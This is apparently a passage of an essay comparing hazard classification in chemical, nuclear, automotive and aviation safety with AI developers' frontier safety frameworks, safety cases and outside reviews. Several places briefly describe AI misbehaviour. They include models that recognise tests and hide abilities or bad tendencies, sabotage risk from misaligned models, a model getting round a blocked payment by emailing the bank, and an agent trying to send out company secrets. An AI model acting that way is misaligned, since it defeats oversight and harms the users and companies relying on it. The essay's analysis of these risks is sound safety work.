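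## How chemical, nuclear, aviation and car safety order the two steps

Kelly's plan takes its levels partly from US nuclear rules, which classify a facility before anyone analyses its hazards in detail. Chemical regulators also classify first, by the amount of a dangerous substance on a site, and the class determines how much analysis the operator has to do. Car and aircraft makers instead start by analysing the hazards of a particular vehicle, and the result determines how strict the engineering has to be. People have died after failures in each procedure, and official investigators have examined why.

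### Chemicals: a quantity triggers the analysis

In the US Code of Federal Regulations, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* requires employers to analyse the hazards of any process that involves a listed chemical at or above a set quantity, which is 1,500 pounds (about 680 kilograms) for chlorine. The rule also covers flammable gases and many flammable liquids in quantities of 10,000 pounds or more.

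The employer must then form a team that includes someone with experience of the process. The team can use HAZOP, failure mode and effects analysis, a fault tree or another suitable method. A new plant can't start up until the team has finished its analysis and the employer has dealt with the team's recommendations. The team must update the analysis at least every five years, and the employer must consider the safety effects of most changes before making them.

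A site with 1,400 pounds of chlorine and nothing else that the rule covers has none of these duties. Guidance attached to the rule suggests that employers cut their stocks below the threshold, which is sensible because a site with less chlorine can release less.

The European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), usually called Seveso III after the Italian town near a 1976 chemical accident, has two tiers. A site enters the lower tier at 10 tonnes of chlorine and the upper tier at 25. Upper-tier operators must write a safety report showing, among other things, that they have put into effect a policy for preventing major accidents.

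The lower EU threshold for chlorine is nearly 15 times the American one, although chlorine is equally poisonous in both places. The American rule mainly protects workers inside the plant, while the EU directive covers major accidents that could also harm neighbours and the environment. So even when the amount of a substance is easy to measure, regulators still have to decide how much harm, and to whom, justifies the extra work.

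The directive also covers sites that hold several substances, each below its own threshold. The operator divides each quantity by its threshold and adds up the results for substances with the same type of hazard. A site with 6 tonnes of chlorine and 10 tonnes of bromine, which has a lower-tier threshold of 20 tonnes, would get

6 ÷ 10 + 10 ÷ 20 = 1.1.

Because the total is at least 1, the site is in the lower tier. Most AI policies have no such rule for a model that comes close to several thresholds at once. A developer could consider near-threshold results together, but probably couldn't add them as fractions, since nobody knows whether half of one dangerous ability and half of another add up to a whole one.

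### Nuclear facilities: a quick screen, then a correction

The Department of Energy's *Hazard Categorization of DOE Nuclear Facilities* (2018) sorts the department's facilities into three hazard categories, with category 1 the most dangerous. A facility with 38.2 grams of plutonium-239 is in category 3. It moves up to category 2 at 1,090 grams, unless an accidental chain reaction is possible, in which case separate limits on fissile material apply.

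These quantities are calculated from the harm a release would cause. The category 3 threshold is the amount that would give a person 30 metres away a dose of 10 rem, twice the annual limit for US radiation workers. For category 2, the dose is 1 rem at just under 300 metres. Anterola and colleagues want to derive AI thresholds in much the same way, but nuclear engineers have measurements of how radioactive material spreads and what it does to the body.

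The first classification is a simple screen. If it puts a facility in one of the categories, the operator can then use a hazard analysis to correct it. For example, the screen assumes that an accident would release half of a facility's phosphorus-32, a radioactive material used in research. If the phosphorus is in a solid or a solution, 1% may be a better estimate, and the threshold rises accordingly:

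12 curies × 0.5 ÷ 0.01 = 600 curies.

The operator must also check that direct radiation from the material doesn't require a lower threshold. The correction can also go the other way if the analysis shows that an accident would release more than the amount assumed in the screen.

However, a facility that the screen puts below category 3 gets no such second look. Its operator is also exempt from the requirement in the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Safety Management* (2020) to establish and maintain a "safety basis", the documented analysis and controls that show a facility can operate safely. If the screen's assumptions underestimate a release, a dangerous facility could go unexamined, whereas overestimating it leads to some unnecessary analysis, which may then lower the category.

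Two of the department's other rules would suit AI well. Analysts must first consider each accident as if no safeguards existed, much as OpenAI tests a version of its model that rarely refuses. If an operator's analysis moves a facility below category 3, the department must approve the change, whereas AI companies mostly make the equivalent decision themselves.

### What the chemical lists missed

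A list of dangerous substances works best when each substance is dangerous by itself. Many chemicals become dangerous only when they are hot, under pressure, impure or mixed with something else. *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002), a study by the US Chemical Safety Board, looked at 167 serious incidents of this sort between January 1980 and June 2001. Forty-eight killed a total of 108 people. More than half of the 167 involved chemicals that the federal process safety rules didn't cover.

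That figure doesn't by itself show that the rules failed. The main rule dates from 1992, when more than half of the period had already passed. If the rules work, the plants they cover should have fewer accidents, which would increase the share that happen elsewhere. The board also calls its data limited.

The stronger evidence is about how the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) chose the reactive chemicals for its 1992 rule. It took them from a set of ratings designed to help emergency crews. The ratings covered only 325 substances and mostly left out reactions between incompatible chemicals, which caused over a third of the incidents. Only 10% of the incidents involved a chemical with one of the top two ratings, the ones OSHA used to choose its list. About 60% involved chemicals that were unrated or had the lowest rating, "no special hazard".

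The US Chemical Safety Board concluded that lists were "an inadequate approach" to reactive hazards, and recommended that OSHA's rule also cover combinations of chemicals and the conditions in a particular process. OSHA responded by trying to raise awareness. The board said this was not enough and the rule still needed revising, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *US CSB continues to call for stronger rules on reactive chemicals*. In August 2026, the rule still relied on a list.

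A longer list would not have prevented all of these accidents. More than 90% involved dangers that chemists had already described in public literature. The cause is known for only about a fifth of the incidents (roughly 33), but in over 60% of those, the company had done too little to identify or evaluate hazards. A duty to analyse their own processes might have made companies look up the published dangers.

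On 17 April 2013, a fire at the West Fertilizer Company in West, Texas, set off about 30 US tons of ammonium nitrate fertiliser. The explosion killed 15 people, most of them emergency responders, and injured more than 260. Ammonium nitrate was not on OSHA's list and still isn't. The rule also exempts retail facilities, which can include businesses that sell fertiliser to farmers.

Adding ammonium nitrate to the list would have helped only if the threshold had been low enough. The EU does list it, but a site with ordinary fertiliser-grade ammonium nitrate enters the lower tier only at 1,250 tonnes. About 27 tonnes exploded in Texas, or 2% of that threshold. The company kept the fertiliser in wooden bins in a wooden building near homes, schools and a nursing home. Anyone who had to write down how a fire might start and who would be nearby would have had good reason to worry about a stock far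 below 1,250 tonnes.

### Cars: the hazard analysis sets the level

Car makers use an international standard, ISO 26262, for the safety of electrical and electronic systems. Engineers imagine a malfunction in a particular driving situation and rate it on three scales:

- **Severity**, from 1 for light or moderate injuries to 3 for injuries that people may not survive.
- **Exposure**, from 1 for very rare situations to 4 for common ones, such as those that take up more than a tenth of driving time.
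- **Controllability**, from 1 if at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm to 3 if fewer than 90% could.

The three ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous design and testing. The standard uses a lookup table, but adding the ratings gives the same answer. A total of 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Below 7, ordinary quality control is enough.

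Suppose a fault in the power steering could turn the wheel without the driver's input. A team might rate the fault like this:

| Situation | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Total | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At motorway speed | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | D |
| While parking | 1 | 4 | 2 | 7 | A |
| At motorway speed, if the team expects 99% of drivers to correct it | 3 | 4 | 1 | 8 | B |

The steering has to meet level D because the worst situation sets the required level. But the last row shows how much that level depends on what the engineers assume about drivers. If they wrongly believe that almost everyone would hold the wheel straight, the required level falls from D to B with no change to the car.

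ISO 26262 deals only with malfunctions. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers systems that cause harm while working as designed, such as a camera that can't make out a pedestrian against a low sun. If the payments assistant treats a forged invoice as genuine, that error is more like the camera's than like a malfunction.

### Aircraft: the one-in-a-billion limit

Aircraft makers begin with a functional hazard assessment. For each function, engineers ask what would happen if it failed or acted when it shouldn't, then classify the effect as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The class determines how rare the failure has to be. The limit is one per billion flight-hours for a catastrophic failure and usually about one per 100,000 for a major one.

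For a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year, the catastrophic limit allows one such failure in about 330 years, and the major limit allows 30 a year. Thirty a year is acceptable if a major failure does no more than give the crew extra work or somewhat reduce their control of the aircraft, so it is very important to put each failure in the right class.

Boeing put a hazard in the wrong class on the 737 MAX. The aircraft's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US transport accident investigator, the NTSB, Boeing classed unintended MCAS activation as "major" because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem.

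Boeing tested the assumption by putting pilots in a simulator and moving the stabiliser, the part of the tail that MCAS controlled, as MCAS would have moved it. But it did not simulate the faults that might cause this movement. In the accidents, a faulty sensor activated MCAS and also set off a stall warning and alerts about airspeed and altitude. The pilots had to make sense of all this at once, shortly after take-off.

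On 29 October 2018, MCAS pushed the nose of a Lion Air flight down more than 20 times in about six minutes before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after a similar sensor fault, killing 157. A different crew had encountered the same fault on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight and landed safely, but the NTSB found that none of the three crews had responded as Boeing assumed.

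Boeing followed the hazard-first order and listed unwanted activation of MCAS as a hazard, but rated it too low. Because Boeing classed the failure as major, the stricter requirements for a catastrophic one did not apply. Those requirements include a rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, which would have made it very hard to justify software that relied on one sensor. A hazard classification can therefore cut off further work, just as a capability tier can.

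In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and had pilots reassess the hazards in a simulator, but it did not correct the hazard rating. The Federal Aviation Administration's review did not catch the problem either, because the agency approved Boeing's assumptions, which were consistent with its own guidance. The NTSB later called for better ways to check what pilots would do. Outside assessors of AI may be just as likely as the developer to miss a mistaken assumption if they hold it too.

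### What carries over to AI

AI differs from these industries most in how well the hazard can be measured. An inspector can weigh a tank of chlorine, and decades of research show what a given release would do, whereas a developer can only infer a model's ability from tests. The Department of Energy classifies a facility by the most material it will ever hold, but nobody knows the most that a model will ever be able to do. An AI developer therefore needs a wider margin below its thresholds than a chemical plant does, and has less justification for stopping all analysis once a model falls below them.

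Training compute can be counted, but it is a much cruder measure than the nuclear quantities. The category 3 threshold for plutonium-238 is 0.152 grams, about 250 times lower than for plutonium-239, because plutonium-238 is far more radioactive per gram. A legal compute threshold counts every operation equally, regardless of how much it adds to the model's capabilities.

The car maker's method depends on knowing what the product is for. Engineers can estimate how often a car is on a motorway, but the developer of a general-purpose model can't say how often someone will ask it about drug doses, because that depends on whether it is used in a game, a hospital or somewhere else. The provider of the payments assistant is closer to the car maker's position because it knows that the assistant will pay bills, can estimate how many invoices arrive each month, and can measure how often users catch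 a bad invoice. Severity, exposure and controllability would be reasonable scales for the assistant's hazards.

The one-in-a-billion limit would be much harder to copy. Nobody tests an aircraft for billions of hours, so engineers reach such figures partly by combining parts that fail independently. If two parts each fail once in 32,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. The same email may fool two AI models that learned from similar data, so a company that uses one to check the other can't multiply their error rates to work out how often both will be wrong.

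These industries' calculations also mostly concern accidents. The Department of Energy tells analysts to consider human errors with a wide range of motives "short of intent to cause harm". Facilities have separate security rules for thieves and saboteurs. An AI developer can't leave intent out of its main analysis, because misuse is the reason for most of its thresholds.

The lesson of the 737 MAX needs the least adjustment. Many AI products rely on a person to approve an action or notice an error, as the assistant does when it asks the user about a new payee. A provider could test this by counting how many people reject a wrong payment, but the test should include the pressures that might accompany one in real use. A forged invoice might come with an urgent email, a threat to cut off the electricity and three other requests for approval. The people taking the test should also be as busy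 as the users will be. Testing them in a quiet demonstration would repeat Boeing's mistake of simulating the effect without its cause.

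## Doing both for one deployment

Boeing started from hazards and American chemical regulators started from a list of substances, but in both cases a mistake in the first step prevented work that might have corrected it. A company that wants the protection of both a capability check and a hazard analysis therefore has to decide how the result of one affects the other.

### The arithmetic of order

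Suppose that 100 products each contain one serious risk. A capability check misses 30 of these risks and a hazard analysis misses 20. The numbers are invented, and real rates for AI are unknown. If the company runs both checks on every product, acts on whatever either one finds, and the two checks miss risks independently of each other, the share that gets past both is

0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06,

so 6 of the 100 risky products reach the public.

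Now suppose the company saves money by analysing hazards only where the capability check has raised a concern. The 30 risky products that the capability check wrongly passed then reach the public, five times as many as when every product gets both checks. The hazard analysis can still help engineers choose safeguards for the other 70, but it doesn't identify any more risky products. If the company instead analysed hazards first and tested capabilities only where that analysis raised a concern, 20 risky products would get through. In either order, the company detects no more risky products than it would with the first check alone.

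The result is worse still if the company holds a product back only when it fails both checks, as would happen if managers dismissed a capability warning whenever the hazard analysis found no problem. The company would then stop 56 of the 100 risky products (0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56) and release the other 44, more than it would release using either check alone.

The figure of 6 depends on the two teams making unrelated mistakes. Suppose both teams accept the developer's incorrect assurance that the model ignores instructions hidden in emails, and so miss the same 10 risks. If the capability team still misses 30 risks in total and the hazard team 20, they miss 20 and 10 of the other 90 respectively. If those misses are independent, both teams miss about 90 × (20 ÷ 90) × (10 ÷ 90) = 2.2 of the 90. Adding the shared 10 brings the total to about 12, twice the original figure.

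The two teams can also catch more risks together than they would if their misses were independent. Capability testers look for help with pathogens, which the payments assistant's hazard table left out, and hazard analysts examine the approval screen, which no test of the bare model includes. If the teams never missed the same risk, they would catch all 100 together. The company therefore gains most when the teams use different evidence and different people, and when the hazard team tests some of the developer's assurances itself.

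### A combined procedure

A procedure that keeps the benefit of both checks could run like this:

1. **Test the model.** The developer compares the model with its capability thresholds and applies the safeguards for its tier. These are the minimum for every product built on the model.
2. **Analyse the product.** The company selling the product lists its losses and hazards, whatever tier the model is in. It can spend less time on a product that could do little harm, but it judges this from the possible losses and not from the tier.
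3. **Exchange results.** Each team sees what the other has found and repeats any work that the findings undermine.
4. **Let either check stop the release.** A pass on one doesn't cancel a failure on the other.
5. **Write down the argument.** The company records why it thinks the product is safe enough, what it has assumed, and which events will reopen the decision.

Mylius describes 14 links in each direction through which STPA and the processes in AI companies' safety policies can exchange results. The next table applies some of them to the payments assistant.

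| Finding | Who uses it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Results of model tests | Hazard analysts, to update their assumptions about the model | The new model gets round a blocked payment by emailing the bank |
| A loss scenario that depends on an ability | The developer, to decide whether it needs a new threshold | The model imitates a user well enough to convince the bank's staff |
| A safeguard that relies on a limit to the model's ability | Model testers, to design a test of that ability | The safeguard fails if the model can find a way to approve its own payees |
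| Missing feedback | Staff who plan monitoring | The bank's warning about a mismatched name never reaches the provider |
| An unsafe control action | Staff who write emergency procedures | Nobody pauses payments after a faulty update |

Mylius recommends working through each link in depth to see what it adds, so the mapping is still an unproven proposal. It also depends on the two companies communicating, so the assistant's provider would need a contract requiring the developer to share relevant test results and give notice before changing the model.

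The written argument is a safety case, and Mylius shows how to build one from an STPA analysis. The top claim is that the system is safe to deploy in a stated setting. It rests on claims that the company prevents each loss, and each of those rests on claims about the hazards that could lead to that loss. Lower levels cover the control actions, the ways they could be unsafe and the scenarios that could make them unsafe. The lowest claims rest on evidence, such as 3,000 simulated attempts to pay an unapproved account. If a test fails or an assumption turns out to be wrong, the company can follow the argument upwards to see which claims have lost their support.

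A case built only this way would have the same gaps as the list of losses, so it also needs a separate claim, directly under the top one, that the product doesn't give people access to the model's most dangerous abilities. The developer's capability results belong under this separate claim.

The company should list in advance the events that reopen the decision, because a team in a hurry can usually persuade itself that a change is minor. The list should include incidents and any new model, tool or group of users. The next table applies the procedure to the assistant, with invented results.

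| Event | Capability check | Hazard analysis | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First launch | The model has the safeguards its tier requires | In 3,000 simulated attempts, 4 payments reach unapproved accounts | Release without payments |
| Repaired payment tool | The earlier result stands | No payment gets through in 3,000 new attempts, and the product meets every other release condition | Add payments, with a spending cap |
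| New model | The model crosses a biology threshold, and the developer's new safeguards don't yet cover requests made through the assistant | The product still meets every release condition | Keep the old model for now |
| New tool that applies for loans | Testers check whether the tool helps the model do anything more dangerous | A forged email could put a user in debt | Keep the tool off until a safeguard passes its test |
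| New users: small firms | The earlier result stands | An employee could approve their own false invoice | Require a second person's approval before admitting firms |
| Two thefts in a week by the same trick | The developer tests whether the trick works in other products | The team finds the assumption that failed | Pause payments to new payees at once, then repeat the affected work |

The two checks give different results at the first launch and again when the new model arrives. Managers could compromise by releasing to a small group, which would help at the first launch because fewer people could lose money. It would help much less with the new model, because one user who wants to make a weapon may be enough to cause serious harm. The company needs to know which check the system failed, and why, before it can tell whether a smaller release would help.

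### Google's sequence

Google publishes a five-step procedure that starts much like a hazard-first one. Staff look for risks that the company's models might create, considering propensities and affordances as well as capabilities. They then test the model for what it could contribute to those risks without safeguards, apply safeguards, assess the remaining risk, and decide whether to accept it.

Google also sets alert thresholds, which are meant to give staff time to react if a model may reach a Critical Capability Level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff prepare a response, usually stronger safeguards. If they judge that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, they may move the alert threshold instead.

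But the later steps depend on the result of the second. Google accepts models below all its levels by default, so it has no residual risk to assess for them under the framework. A mistakenly low result would go uncorrected unless Google's other safety practices or its monitoring after release caught it. A new group of users would not by itself reopen the assessment.

When Google decides whether to accept a misuse risk, it may consider whether other public models are as capable and have few safeguards. If so, releasing one more probably adds little risk. That is sensible for one release, but if every company reasons this way, each can cite the others' weak safeguards to justify its own release. Anthropic allows a similar argument but requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, to approve any decision that relies heavily on it.

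### Anthropic's Risk Reports and METR's reviews

Anthropic's regular Risk Reports grew out of a trial in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a very low but "not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute to a later catastrophe. The company's policy now requires a report every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's public models and some internal ones, and explains the threat models, the evidence about capabilities and behaviour, the safeguards, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve each report.

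The policy also requires an analysis between reports after certain events. One is publicly releasing a model significantly more capable than any whose risks Anthropic has already analysed in public. Another is finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, in which case Anthropic has 30 days to publish. Neither requirement applies when a customer connects an old model to a bank account.

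Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines both approaches in one argument about misalignment. Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to exist undetected, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from milder kinds. It also claims that its threat modelling is sufficient, a claim about whether the list of hazards is complete.

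These claims could fail together, even though they look like separate layers of protection. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it thinks. If they do, they could hide both their abilities and their bad tendencies, so two of the claims could be wrong for the same reason.

METR has mostly agreed with Anthropic's conclusions but found the arguments for them weak. Anthropic argued in its February report that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) concluded in its original review of the section on this risk that the report did not adequately support that claim.

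Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), reviewing the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reached a similar verdict. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of what Anthropic would need to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they weren't sure its methods would detect a higher risk. On their account, most of the protection comes from the models' limited abilities, so it will weaken as models improve.

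Their review was fairly light. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part. It made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. METR had much more access to non-public data for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

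The two reviews of the August report appeared on 20 October and 5 November, more than three months after that date. They can improve Anthropic's next decision but came too late to affect the release of those models. Anthropic's policy requires outside review if a report covers a model past the automated research threshold and leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk. It also requires a review, public or private, if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one.

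Outsiders have still learned a good deal from the reports. Zvi Mowshowitz was sceptical of them at first, but writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was wrong, because Anthropic disclosed new and sometimes alarming information that it could have withheld.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI has moved part of the decision to before the model is finished. In guidelines of 28 September 2026, it wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration and accepts that such cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

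An article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how OpenAI would check the argument. A colleague looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent report, which includes an independent view of the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders in research and safety then review the argument, and each of them can veto the run. If somebody finds a new problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a security flaw, OpenAI must start its plan for pausing all the affected runs.

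That is a properly named reopening event. The dissent report should also help expose shared assumptions if its writer doesn't simply accept the training team's evidence. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. The company was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them, so there was no record yet of how often anyone used a veto.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides the work into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with different protections at each stage. This division would have suited the Hugging Face incident, where the harm came before any public release. But the stages are those of the model's development and release, so the payments assistant's provider would still have to analyse its own product.

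### How the published frameworks score

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored twelve companies' written commitments. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%.

| Area | Median score | Score from copying the best commitments |
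|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to find risks that nobody had listed. Their frameworks concentrated on fixed categories such as weapons and cyberattacks, and had no process for noticing a new kind of threat. A developer with a fixed list can test everything on it well and still miss a large share of hazards, and a filter would let those hazards through. Every company also scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge when residual risk is too high.

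The scores reflect whether a commitment appears in a document, not how good it is or whether the company keeps it. A company may also do more than it writes down. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have published new policies since. In its current framework, Google commits to looking for further risk domains and names internal taxonomies, staff expertise and outside research as sources, but it doesn't set out a systematic method.

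### Cost

Running both checks takes more work than using one as a filter, and much of the extra work falls on small companies. The developer tests its model once, but each product needs its own hazard analysis. If 300 companies building on one model each spent four engineer-weeks on theirs, the total would be 1,200 engineer-weeks. A start-up with three engineers would need all of them for about seven working days.

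Seven days is a reasonable time to spend on an assistant that can empty a bank account, but a chat window with no tools might need only an afternoon. A large company with hundreds of small products may still want to use a capability check to filter which ones get a hazard analysis. It can estimate what the filter misses by analysing a random sample of the products excused. Suppose the check excuses 200 products and the company analyses 20 of them. If 3 of the 20 have serious hazards, the best estimate is that 30 of the 200 do. With a sample this small, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 76, but even 6 might be enough to justify changing the filter.

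### Delay

OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases. Delay has drawbacks for users too, and can be unsafe if it holds up a security fix.

Much of the delay is avoidable because the two teams can work at the same time and a change doesn't always require repeating the whole analysis. If the assistant gains a tool for loan applications, the provider can trace which hazards and claims the tool affects and review only those. It can also let staff remove a permission or pause payments immediately and do the paperwork afterwards.

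Commercial pressure is harder to address. In one of Mylius's scenarios, a safety team detects an AI agent trying to send out company secrets, but research leaders want to finish a high-priority project and the security staff lack the authority to shut the agent down. A second check would not help, because the company already knows about the danger. Someone needs the power to stop the work and the ability to use it without losing their job.

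### Arguments written to justify a decision

A company can also run both checks and then write a safety case for a release it has already decided on. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises existing work on safety cases for frontier AI on roughly these grounds. It finds that researchers mostly treat the safety case as something to write after development, to show that the finished model lacks dangerous abilities. In older industries, engineers start the case at the beginning of development and maintain it until they retire the system.

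They compare this with aircraft engines, which are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design. Tests are only one part of the argument that an engine is safe. A developer that tests a finished model, finds nothing wrong and calls it safe has left out most of what a safety case should contain. The result can be "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise to approve what the company was going to do anyway.

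Feakins and colleagues would probably welcome OpenAI's decision to ask for documentation during training, but they object to separate cases for separate stages, such as one for pretraining alone. Choices made in training affect what can go wrong in use, so cases that each look sound could miss a problem that spans them all. This difficulty is severe for the payments assistant's provider, because another company made the training decisions and may not want to disclose them.

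Some critics would abandon safety cases altogether. According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks safety cases have bad effects on how people reason and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a good safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout development. Mylius adds that even a company that can't make a strong safety case would assess its risks better with a systematic set of loss scenarios.

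Both replies assume that the company is willing to be persuaded by what it finds. The company can make this more likely by fixing its release conditions before anyone sees the results, and by starting the safety case while the design can still change. An outside reviewer could then ask what the case has changed. If the answer for the payments assistant is a lower spending cap, a redesigned approval screen and a two-week launch delay, the case probably influenced the decision. If the case has changed nothing since its first draft, the reviewer should check whether the company set the launch date before work on the case began.
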